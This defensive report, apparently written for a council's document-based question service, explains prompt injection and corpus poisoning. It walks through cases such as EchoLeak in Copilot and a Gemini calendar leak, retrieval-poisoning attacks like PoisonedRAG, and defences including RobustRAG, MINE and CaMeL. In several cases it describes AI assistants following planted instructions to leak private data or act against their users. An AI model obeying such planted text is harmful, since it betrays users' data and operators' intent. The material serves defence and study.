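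Text in the input can replace the operator's instructions even when nobody intends an attack. Zverev and colleagues show a simulated email assistant, built on a Phi-3 model and told to summarise messages and ignore any requests in them. When a message included a request for a quick confirmation, the assistant sent one. Similarly, a draft notice in the council's corpus might still contain an editor's reminder to cut the section on refunds, and a model that acted on the reminder would leave refunds out of its answer.

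### When the service can read private data or send something out

The council might extend its service so that a resident can ask when her permit expires. The model would then read residents' records, and an attacker might be able to steal them. To do so, he needs his text to reach the model, the model to have access to private data, and some of its output to reach him.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files, met all of these conditions in early 2025. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and called it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, in which the attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved that email, displaying the answer could send confidential data to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything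 and saw no sign of the theft. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its list of sites that the display was allowed to contact.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also began with an email and gathered data from the victim's inbox,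 but the victim had to click a link for the data to leave, while EchoLeak required no mistake by the victim.

The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a January 2026 case in which the company Miggo Security put an instruction in the description of a meeting invitation. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini an ordinary question about his schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of his private meetings into a new calendar event and gave him a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the sender of the invitation could read the new event. Like EchoLeak, this was a demonstration by researchers, and the flaw was fixed before they published it.

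Data left Copilot when the screen displayed an answer, and it left Gemini through a shared calendar, so neither product needed a command for sending data to strangers. To find out whether its service can leak data, an operator therefore has to check everything that happens to the output, not just the list of tools. The operator may also have trouble noticing a leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, fixed in August 2025, that would have sent data from the provider's own servers, so monitoring on the victim's computers might not have detected it.

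### Can the flaw be removed?

*Parameterised queries* reliably prevent SQL injection. The software sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never runs that text as a command. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

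David C argues that prompt injection differs in kind from SQL injection. A database executes commands and stores data, so engineers can enforce the existing distinction between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers use training and markers to try to add the distinction, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way engineers fixed SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that can be tricked into misusing its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Operators can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and those that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model. This is a change of view for the NCSC, which had said two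 years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion about its browser agent, Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to find attacks, including an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained Atlas against the attacks it found, but it still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The admission is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) that no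 existing agent was secure against such attacks. OpenAI is more hopeful, and expects that finding attacks before outsiders do will make them steadily harder and more expensive.

Pant and colleagues claim to have proved that prevention inside the model can't be perfect. Suppose a detector has to decide from a hidden state whether a piece of text came from the operator or from an outsider, and the two are equally common. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

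error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same hidden states and 0 if they produce them equally often. With TV at 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. At the entrance to the network some overlap is certain, because the word "the" gets the same numbers in an instruction as in a passage. In later layers, the hidden state also depends on the markers around the word, and there Pant and colleagues simply assume that the two kinds overlap. If the software stops outsiders from inserting real markers, the input does contain the information about who wrote what, and the formula doesn't show that a network has to lose it.

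They also argue that developers can train a model on only finitely many wordings, while an attacker has no such limit. This argument is more convincing, and it explains why good test results are never a guarantee. But they show only that developers can't ensure a model's decisions about refusals and tools stay the same when an outsider encodes the same content differently. The council needs a different property, because a model that obeyed every contractor's instructions, however they were encoded, would have this one.

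Their result also doesn't apply to systems in which a separate program decides what the model may do. David C recommends such systems, citing 2025 work by Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich and by Beurer-Kellner and others. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't read its files, so under this rule Copilot couldn't have read them either while the stranger's email was in its context, and EchoLeak would have failed. But Copilot also couldn't answer any question that needed both an outside email and an internal file.

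People who say the flaw is permanent and people who say design can contain it can both be right, because the first group means the model and the second means the system around it. Under the rule, the council's extended service would never look up a resident's permit while a contractor's document is in the context. The rule is much less useful for the original service, which only answers questions. A contractor has no right to advise residents in the council's name, so the model would have to stop answering whenever the search returned one of his documents, including the one that lists which bays are closed for painting.

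## How false or hostile documents enter the corpus

A contractor's document can mislead residents without giving the model any instruction. Suppose it falsely states that a resident's permit costs 60 pounds. If the search returns that passage, a model that follows the council's rules exactly will answer "60 pounds". *Corpus poisoning* means placing a false or hostile document in the corpus so that the search retrieves it and it affects the answers.

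### What "trusted" describes

The council's corpus is called trusted because the council admitted the documents in it, but an admitted document can still be false. The model has no way to tell a false notice from a genuine one, since it receives both as passages of text.

Services often have more ways in than their operators have thought about. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026) lists helpdesk tickets, wiki edits, customer feedback and shared notes. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, add edited Wikipedia pages, hostile websites and insiders. The council might have these five:

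| Route | Who can write the text | What an approval can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Any member of staff with access | Someone overwrites the file later |
| Submitted forms and documents | Contractors and applicants | Staff read the page on screen, but the software also extracts hidden text |
| Helpdesk tickets | Any resident | A resident's mistaken claim enters the index along with the reply |
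| Crawled web pages | Whoever controls the site | The page changes after the council has approved its address |
| Edited wiki | Every editor | The software copies the page before anyone undoes a bad edit |

Approval should apply to one version of a text, not to a file name or a web address. Staff should read the text that the software extracted. Open sources are the hardest to control. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study's cautious estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

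### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

Training can make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, which come from someone other than its operator, but a planted falsehood works even if the model follows its operator's instructions perfectly. The council told the model to find the fee in the passages, report it and cite the source, so the model reports the false fee and cites the passage that contains it.

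As with the misprinted closing time, the answer and its citation pass their checks because the passage supports the claim. Screening documents for commands also fails to catch a false fee, which looks like any other fee.

### Five planted texts among millions

According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the attacker's target question (the *retrieval condition*), and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the *generation condition*). When they planted texts that the search returned every time but that contained no answer, the model gave the attacker's answer to at most 6% of the questions.

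The main test used 100 factual questions from each of three public sets. For each question, the attacker chose a wrong answer and planted five false texts, and the search returned five passages. The attacker could neither read the corpus nor try out the search or the model. The table shows the share of questions to which Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer. The third column gives the results when the attacker also tuned the false texts so that the search would return them, and the fourth gives the results without this tuning.

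| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Falsehoods tuned for the search | Falsehoods not tuned | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 69% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 57% | 71% |

The peer-reviewed version of *PoisonedRAG*, from 2025, gives a headline figure of 90%. Planted instructions did worse than tuned falsehoods, partly because the search returned them less often. The results for untuned falsehoods are more worrying for an operator, because an ordinary false text on the right subject often succeeds without any technical effort.

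The attack by Zou and colleagues worked on 94–100% of the questions, even with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The number of planted texts mattered more than the size of the corpus. The attacker planted five texts and the search returned five passages, so on Natural Questions 96% of the text given to the model was planted, leaving almost nothing genuine to compare it with. The attack worked less often when the search returned more than five passages.

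An attacker may not be able to place five texts for every question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same attack succeeded on 58% of Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B when only one text was planted, compared with 97% for five in the original test. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes a stronger attack that needs only one document, even for questions that require several facts, and reports success against six models. In the council's case, one long document could supply all five passages, because the software splits long documents into many passages. Limiting how many passages from one contributor can enter the context would leave more room for genuine ones.

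The attacker also has to guess the question, but some questions are easy to predict, such as a resident asking what a permit costs. The guess doesn't have to match the exact wording. After GPT-4 reworded the questions in the three sets, the attack still succeeded on 87%, 93% and 79% of them.

The models in the test are several years old, but newer models may be no harder to mislead. The newer models in Jeripity Venkata's test also followed false sentences when restricted to the document.

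### Whether the search returns the planted text

Many studies of planted instructions put the hostile text straight into the model's context, so they don't test whether a search would retrieve it. Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections, with 100 questions from each and one planted text per question. When the planted text was an instruction with nothing added to help the search find it, it never appeared among the first five results.

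That is reassuring only if attackers don't tune their text to be retrieved. When Chang and colleagues tuned a short addition to the text for each question, the search returned the text nearly every time in seven of the collections, and usually for more than 80% of the questions in two harder ones. The attacker needed access to the embedding model but not to the corpus, and the tuning cost as little as 21 cents per question.

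The untuned instruction failed because it was unrelated to the questions. A false statement about permit fees is already on topic, so it doesn't have this problem, as the results for untuned falsehoods suggest. An instruction inside an otherwise ordinary document about parking bays probably doesn't have it either, because the search could return the document for its genuine content.

As in PoisonedRAG, the size of the collection made no visible difference, but competition from genuine documents did. Chang and colleagues measured how closely the fifth-best genuine document matched each question, since a planted text has to rank above that document to get into the first five. In MS-MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A subject that many genuine documents cover closely is therefore harder to poison. The council would be most vulnerable on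 a question its documents don't answer, such as the one about pensioners, because a planted page announcing that pensioners park free would have little to compete with.

These results may overstate the danger for some services. The tuning carried over unevenly between embedding models. Text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues also tested dense search alone. Adding a reranker, or the word matching that Tang and colleagues recommend, might lower the planted text's rank.

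### Answers that tell the resident nothing

An attacker may only want to make the service useless. Earlier work showed that a single planted document can make a model refuse a question that the corpus answers, but operators can detect this by counting refusals. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies a less visible result called a *soft failure*, in which the model writes a fluent reply on the right subject but never commits to an answer. For example, when asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", the model discusses the song and then cites conflicts between sources that the attacker has made up.

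The study used 100 questions from each of three sets, all of which the system had answered properly before the attack. Planting one document per question turned more than 79% of the answers into soft failures and fewer than 15% into open refusals. The attacker could query the service and read its replies, but had no access to its internals. The percentages are a rough guide to current services, because most of the tests used Llama-2 and Mistral models from 2023 and a language model judged how informative each answer was.

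This attack exploits a sensible rule in the council's service, which tells the model to report conflicts between documents. If the conflict over the fee is invented, the model still follows the rule when it replies that the sources disagree, and residents will assume that the council's documents are a mess. Staff could detect the change by asking the service a fixed list of questions with known answers every day and flagging any reply about the fee that no longer contains "40 pounds", however fluent it is.

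### Controlling admission

The most direct remedy is to check documents before they enter the index, but researchers have given this little attention. Xu and colleagues surveyed work on secure retrieval up to April 2026. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 concerned text placed in the corpus before any search. Only four of the 56 papers mainly about defences addressed that stage.

An admission check needs *provenance*, a record of where a text came from and what has happened to it since. The council could record who supplied each document, who approved it, when the approval expires and which subjects it is approved as a source on. It could also store a *hash*, a short code computed from the text. If the text later changes, its hash will no longer match the stored one, and the software can withdraw the document until someone has reread it.

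The list of permitted subjects would stop the false fee in this example. If only the finance department's documents may supply fees, the software can omit the contractor's passage when a resident asks what a permit costs, but still use it to say which bays are closed for painting. This depends on the software recognising that a question is about fees, which it will sometimes fail to do.

A text with known provenance can still be false. A finance officer can mistype the fee or falsify it, and the record will only show who did it. The method also takes staff time, so it is practical for a few hundred council documents but not for millions of crawled pages.

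### Filters in the search

Software can also look for signs of tampering when it searches, but the obvious methods do poorly. Removing duplicates made no difference to the PoisonedRAG results. Another method flags text as unnatural if a language model assigns it a low probability, but Zou and colleagues could not filter out planted texts this way without also rejecting many genuine ones.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two filters that work on similarity scores. Dense search normally gives each document a single embedding, and a short passage tuned to match a question can dominate it. RAGPart splits the document into fragments, computes an embedding for each and averages them in different combinations. It then searches once with each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

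Suppose a planted document has three fragments whose similarities to the question are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If similarity is a dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers in two embeddings), averaging two fragments' embeddings also averages their similarity scores. The three possible pairs therefore score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. A genuine notice whose fragments all score 0.6 also scores 0.6 for every pair, so it ranks above the planted document in all three searches.

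RAGMask first fetches more passages than the model needs. It then hides one short stretch of a passage at a time and recomputes the passage's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the passages again. A passage that was retrieved only because of a few tuned words drops out. A genuine page that mentions the permit fee in one sentence could also drop out, because that sentence may account for most of its similarity to the question.

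Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both filters with two corpora, four embedding models and four ways of tuning. They report that the filters consistently reduced how often the search returned a planted document and had little effect on normal use. But the planted documents were irrelevant text altered to make the search return it. Every part of a false fee notice is relevant to a question about fees, so neither filter has much to detect. Xu and colleagues describe the same weakness in many other defences, which assume that poisoned text looks unusual, while newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus.

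### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method for limiting the influence of planted passages that get through. The model answers the question separately for each passage, seeing only that one. Software then discards the replies that say "I don't know" and combines the rest. A planted passage, whether it contains a falsehood or an instruction, can therefore corrupt only its own reply.

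For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Let A be the number of genuine passages that lead to the most common answer, B the number that lead to the runner-up, and k the number of planted passages. At worst, the planted passages add k votes to the runner-up. If A − B is greater than k, the most common answer therefore wins whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

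Suppose the council's search returns ten passages, two of which are planted and give the fee as 60 pounds. If five genuine passages give 40 pounds and the other three don't mention the fee, the vote is five to two for 40 pounds. The guarantee holds because 5 − 0 is greater than 2. If only one genuine passage gives the fee, the vote is two to one for 60 pounds, and the service gives that answer.

Open questions are harder, because "40 pounds" and "The fee is £40" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords. It keeps each keyword that appears in enough of the replies that gave an answer. For short answers, the default threshold is 20% of those replies or three replies, whichever is lower. The model then writes the final answer using only these keywords, listed alphabetically without their counts.

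| | Five genuine passages give the fee | One genuine passage gives the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with "40" | 5 | 1 |
| Replies with "60" | 2 | 2 |
| Majority vote | 40, guaranteed | 60 |
| Keywords kept, share 0.2 | 40 and 60 (threshold 1.4) | 40 and 60 (threshold 0.6) |
| Keywords kept, share 0.4 | 40 (threshold 2.8) | 60 (threshold 1.2) |

With the default share, the true and false fees both remain in either case, and the model has to choose between them without information about which was more common. Raising the share to 0.4 removes the false fee when five genuine passages give the true one, but when only one does, it removes the true fee and leaves the false one.

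In tests with one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The guarantee covers every possible attack, so results against particular attacks were better. Two known attacks, including PoisonedRAG, succeeded on up to 97% of short-answer questions without the defence and at most 15% with it. When half of the ten passages were planted, they could guarantee no correct answers. These figures come from small models from 2023, but the arithmetic of the vote applies to any model.

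Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG needs many genuine passages that each answer the question alone, and that running the model once per passage takes too much computation. Each run reads only one passage, so the added computation is less than the number of runs suggests. In Xiang and colleagues' measurements, answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as usual. The need for many genuine passages is a more serious problem for the council. A well-kept corpus gives each fee in one place, and the vote fails when only one passage has the answer. Answering from each passage separately also prevents the model from combining the passage on concession cards with the one that says every pensioner gets a card.

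The council could change the rule so that the service declines to answer whenever the replies disagree. Two planted passages would then no longer produce "60 pounds", but a single one would stop residents from getting any answer about fees. Ranking sources by authority avoids both outcomes, because the finance department's one notice would outrank any number of contractors' documents.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

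Some false documents will get past every check, and the council will learn of them from complaints. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tool for finding the text responsible. During normal operation, it records each question, the answer and the exact passages the model read. When someone reports a wrong answer, the tool hides suspicious stretches of those passages one at a time and reruns the model each time. If hiding one sentence in the contractor's document changes the answer from 60 pounds to 40, that sentence caused the error.

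Staff can then delete the sentence and keep the rest of the document, including the list of closed bays. They can use the provenance record to see what else the same contractor supplied. Cui and Liu tested the tool with five families of attack and six models. In their own benchmark, it gave the best balance between finding planted text and flagging legitimate text by mistake.

The tool finds what caused an answer, whether the answer is true or false. Hiding the fee in the genuine notice would also change a correct answer, so someone still has to know the correct fee. If two planted passages give the same figure, hiding only one of them may not change the answer. Tracing also starts only after a resident has received the wrong answer and someone has noticed.

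### Deferring to passages or resisting them

Making a model follow the passages over its memory also prevents it from using that memory to detect false passages. Suppose an attacker plants a page claiming that drivers no longer need insurance. A model that relied on its memory could reject that page, but it would also reject a correct page stating the council's new fee.

| Passage in the context | A model that defers to passages | A model that trusts its memory |
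|---|---|---|
| Genuine notice: the fee is 40 pounds | "40 pounds" | "30 pounds", the old fee |
| Planted notice: the fee is 60 pounds | "60 pounds" | "30 pounds" |
| Planted page: drivers need no insurance | Repeats the claim | Rejects the claim |

The correction Wu and colleagues tried moved GPT-4o from the middle column of the table towards the right one, with the gains and losses the table would suggest. A version of RobustRAG for long answers has a similar trade-off. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when given each passage separately. If the top two totals are too close, it uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages. An attacker can't influence that token through the corpus, but it comes from the model's memory, which the council has ruled out as a source.

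The software could still check each new document against the model's memory. It would ask the model the questions that the document answers, without showing the model the text, and send any disagreement to a member of staff. Residents would still get answers only from the documents. This check would catch the page about insurance, but it would also flag a page every time the council raised a fee. It would miss a planted notice that pensioners pay half, because the model would guess that too.

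## Defences against injected instructions

The firm that paints the parking bays may have planted an instruction in its text to recommend its own car park to anyone who asks where to park. The council can mark the firm's text as data, choose a model trained to ignore such instructions, or filter out the instruction before the model reads it. The council can also assume that the model will sometimes follow the instruction, and limit the damage.

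### Marking the untrusted text

The defences that are easiest to add change only the prompt. Software can put *delimiters*, special marks, around each passage and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But an attacker who knows the marks can write the closing one into a document, so that the rest of its text seems to come from outside the passage. *Spotlighting*, which Hines and others at Microsoft proposed in 2024, includes methods that mark the passage throughout. The software might put an unusual character between all the words, or encode the passage so that the model can still read it but it no longer looks like ordinary prose. *Sandwiching* repeats the user's question after the passages, so that the last request the model reads is the user's.

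In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) compared several defences on 694 questions whose passages contained a planted instruction. They used five styles of attack, ranging from a bare command to conversational text that moves gradually from the subject of the question to the attacker's request. With Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, spotlighting by delimiters lowered the success rate of bare commands from 37% to 25%. It barely affected the conversational attacks, which succeeded 97% of the time with it and 98% without. Sandwiching reduced the average success rate across all five styles from 70% to 29%.

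These methods add an instruction to the input and depend on the model following it instead of the attacker's. The added instruction can be less effective in long inputs. When Phan and colleagues used a simple reminder not to follow instructions in the data, 43% of attacks succeeded with short passages and 81% with passages averaging about 4,000 words. The council's service fetches only a few passages, which should help. Marking them takes very little effort and is worth doing, but it can't be the only protection.

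### Training the model to ignore it

In 2024, Wallace and others at OpenAI described the ranking of operator, user and documents that developers train models to follow, which they called the *instruction hierarchy*. They trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the operator's purpose, such as a resident's request for a shorter answer, and to ignore those that conflict with it.

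StruQ, by Chen and others, is stricter and treats nothing in the data as an instruction. Software puts the operator's task and the data into separately marked parts of the input, and deletes copies of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't fake them. The training examples contain planted commands, each paired with the answer the model should give if it ignores the command. SecAlign, a later method by the same group, uses similar examples for preference training. For a question about where to park, the preferred answer would list the free bays behind the library, and the rejected one would recommend the firm's car park. Chen and others reported that fewer than 10% of attacks succeeded against SecAlign models, even when the attacks were more sophisticated than those in the training data.

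Such training can make a model less useful, as it did for the Llama-2 model that answered only 16.5% of the operator's own questions after preference training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that a model trained on a few hand-written attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks and scenarios. OpenAI used self-play to train a model called GPT-Red that generates attacks automatically, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

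*ASIDE* (2025) changes the network's input as well as its training. In an ordinary model, a word has the same initial embedding whether it is in the operator's instructions or in a passage. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding's numbers into pairs and changes each pair (a, b) to (−b, a). If "recommend" has the pair (3, 1) in the council's instructions, it has (−1, 3) in the firm's document. The rotation preserves the similarities between data words, so the model can learn to read the rotated text with some further training. Software applies the rotation based on a text's source, so nothing the firm writes can remove it.

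The rotation removes the overlap at the network's input that Pant and colleagues pointed out. It doesn't guarantee that the model will use the difference, because a rotated command still reaches every later layer and only training makes the model disregard it. An operator also can't add the rotation to a closed model.

### Filtering what the model reads

A detector looks for planted instructions in the retrieved text. Many of these instructions are hard to recognise without the question, because ordinary documents often contain commands, such as "Disregard last year's notice" in a notice about fees. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, therefore trained a small model (about 500 million weights) to read the question and the passages together and label the pair safe, suspicious or malicious.

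To test whether context helped, Rai made 120 pairs of examples. Each pair put the same sentence in two contexts, one where it belonged and one where it was an attack. The detector labelled both examples correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for a public classifier that saw only the passages. On the main test set of 659 examples, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe examples. But the same language model wrote the training and test examples, and Rai didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector. The detector flagged only 0.7% of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions and so were outside what he had trained it to detect.

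Even a false-alarm rate of 2.6% is a problem when attacks are rare. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found planted instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. If attacks were that rare in the passages the council's service retrieves, a million questions answered from one passage each would produce about 10 attacks and 26,000 false alarms. An attacker who targeted the council would increase the number of attacks without reducing the number of false alarms. About 70% of the planted instructions in the survey were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so the council could avoid many of them by indexing only visible text.

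MINE, the method that Phan and colleagues propose, doesn't look for attacks. It keeps the text most relevant to the question, on the assumption that a planted command is usually about something else. The software splits the passages into spans of at least 50 characters, computes an embedding for each and looks for a set of spans with a high score:

score = −½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4 × spread

Here s is the similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the set, and the spread is the average squared distance of the spans from that average. The first term raises the score when the spans are relevant, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other. For example, two sentences about the permit fee that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.82 to each other score 0.57 as a set. If the software replaces one with an unrelated command that has a similarity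 of 0.2 to the question and 0.16 to the remaining sentence, the score falls to 0.09.

The software can't check every possible set of spans, so it gives each span a weight and adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the score. It then keeps the spans with the largest weights, five for short passages and forty for long ones. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first four columns of figures are averages over the five ordinary attack styles, and the last two are for an attack the researchers designed to get past MINE.

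| Defence | Short passages: correct answers | Short passages: attack succeeded | Long passages: correct answers | Long passages: attack succeeded | Long passages, attack on MINE: correct answers | Long passages, attack on MINE: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 70.5% | 29.9% | 75.5% | 2.9% | 98.9% |
| Spotlighting | 45.2% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 58.0% | – | – |
| Sandwiching | 68.2% | 29.4% | 69.9% | 25.5% | 58.5% | 39.8% |
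| Trained detector | 69.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| MINE | 91.9% | 0.6% | 89.3% | 0.4% | 65.1% | 23.2% |

The trained detector, INDIRECT-PIA, let no attacks through but often removed the evidence too. Against conversational attacks in short passages, it left the model only 4% of its correct answers. MINE removed much less of the evidence. On short passages without an attack, the model answered 92.2% of the questions correctly with MINE and 92.5% without it.

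Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence against a fully adaptive attacker, but the comparison is uneven. They designed their attack to get past MINE's relevance filter, by planting two sentences on the question's subject at opposite ends of the text. They didn't design a separate attack for each rival defence. On short passages, sandwiching let through 16.3% of these attacks, compared with 29.4% of ordinary ones. A different attack might also succeed against MINE more than 23.2% of the time.

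MINE's assumption is also doubtful for the council. An instruction to recommend a car park is closely related to a question about where to park, so the filter could well rank it near the top. The method is also designed for ordinary prose, and Phan and colleagues concede that it may split tables badly, which matters because the council publishes its fees in a table.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

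Many tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker can study a defence and adapt the attack to it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the developers of several defences hadn't tested them against adaptive attacks. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites Nasr and others, who found in October 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

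A low success rate for one attempt gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Developers now publish success rates in *system cards*, the reports they release with new models. The table compares Anthropic's figures for multiple attempts with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt figures.

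| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
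| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |

The figures for Opus 5 and 4.8 come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan is a security firm that builds such tests. Each observed rate is below the predicted one, probably because the attempts aren't independent. Some targets fail quickly while others resist every attack, so further attempts raise the rate by less than the formula implies. Even so, Opus 4.5 was more than thirteen times as likely to fail within 100 attempts as in one.

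Whether an injection succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer screen, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, which Anthropic's added safeguards lowered to 57.1%. In browser tests of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With so few scenarios, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

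Anthropic's card also reports results for rival models on the same Gray Swan test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's own card, updated in August 2026, gives success rates per attempt for Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks by GPT-Red and 3.77% for indirect attacks. The companies used different attacks and settings, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. But the much higher rate for indirect attacks is worrying for a service whose main risk is in its documents.

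*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an independent test in which an attacking model revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from the model's input. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all. Of the nine defences tested, every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The code could look for the secrets because the operator knew them in advance, but the council can't list every sentence that would favour the firm's car park.

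For the council, one planted document can amount to many attempts, because each resident's question that retrieves it is worded differently and gives the instruction another chance to work. If an instruction worked 1% of the time, 100 such questions would mislead one resident on average. That does little harm if the answer only favours a car park, but if the service could send out residents' records, one success might be enough for the attacker. This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. The published tests mostly involve attacks with an obvious result, such as an unauthorised action, so they may miss a model that follows an instruction only slightly, for example by putting the firm's car park at the top of a list.

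### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) prevents any model that reads untrusted text from choosing actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 *dual LLM* proposal, in which a privileged model plans the work and a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text.

Suppose a resident asks the council's service to email her the list of bays closed for painting. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

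1. The privileged model receives only the resident's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that searches the documents, extracts the closed bays and sends the list to the resident.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the retrieved document in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the document and returns the list of bays, which also goes into a variable.
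4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. A value computed from the firm's document keeps that record, however many steps the program puts it through.
5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the values against the operator's rules. It might send the email automatically to the address on the resident's account, but block any address that came from a document or ask her to approve it.

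An instruction in the firm's document to send residents' records elsewhere has no effect on the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before the document was opened. The rules in the last step close a gap in the earlier dual LLM design. If the software has to find the recipient's address in a document, an attacker can make the quarantined model return his own address instead. The program still follows its plan but sends the data to the wrong person. CaMeL can stop this because it records that the address came from an untrusted source.

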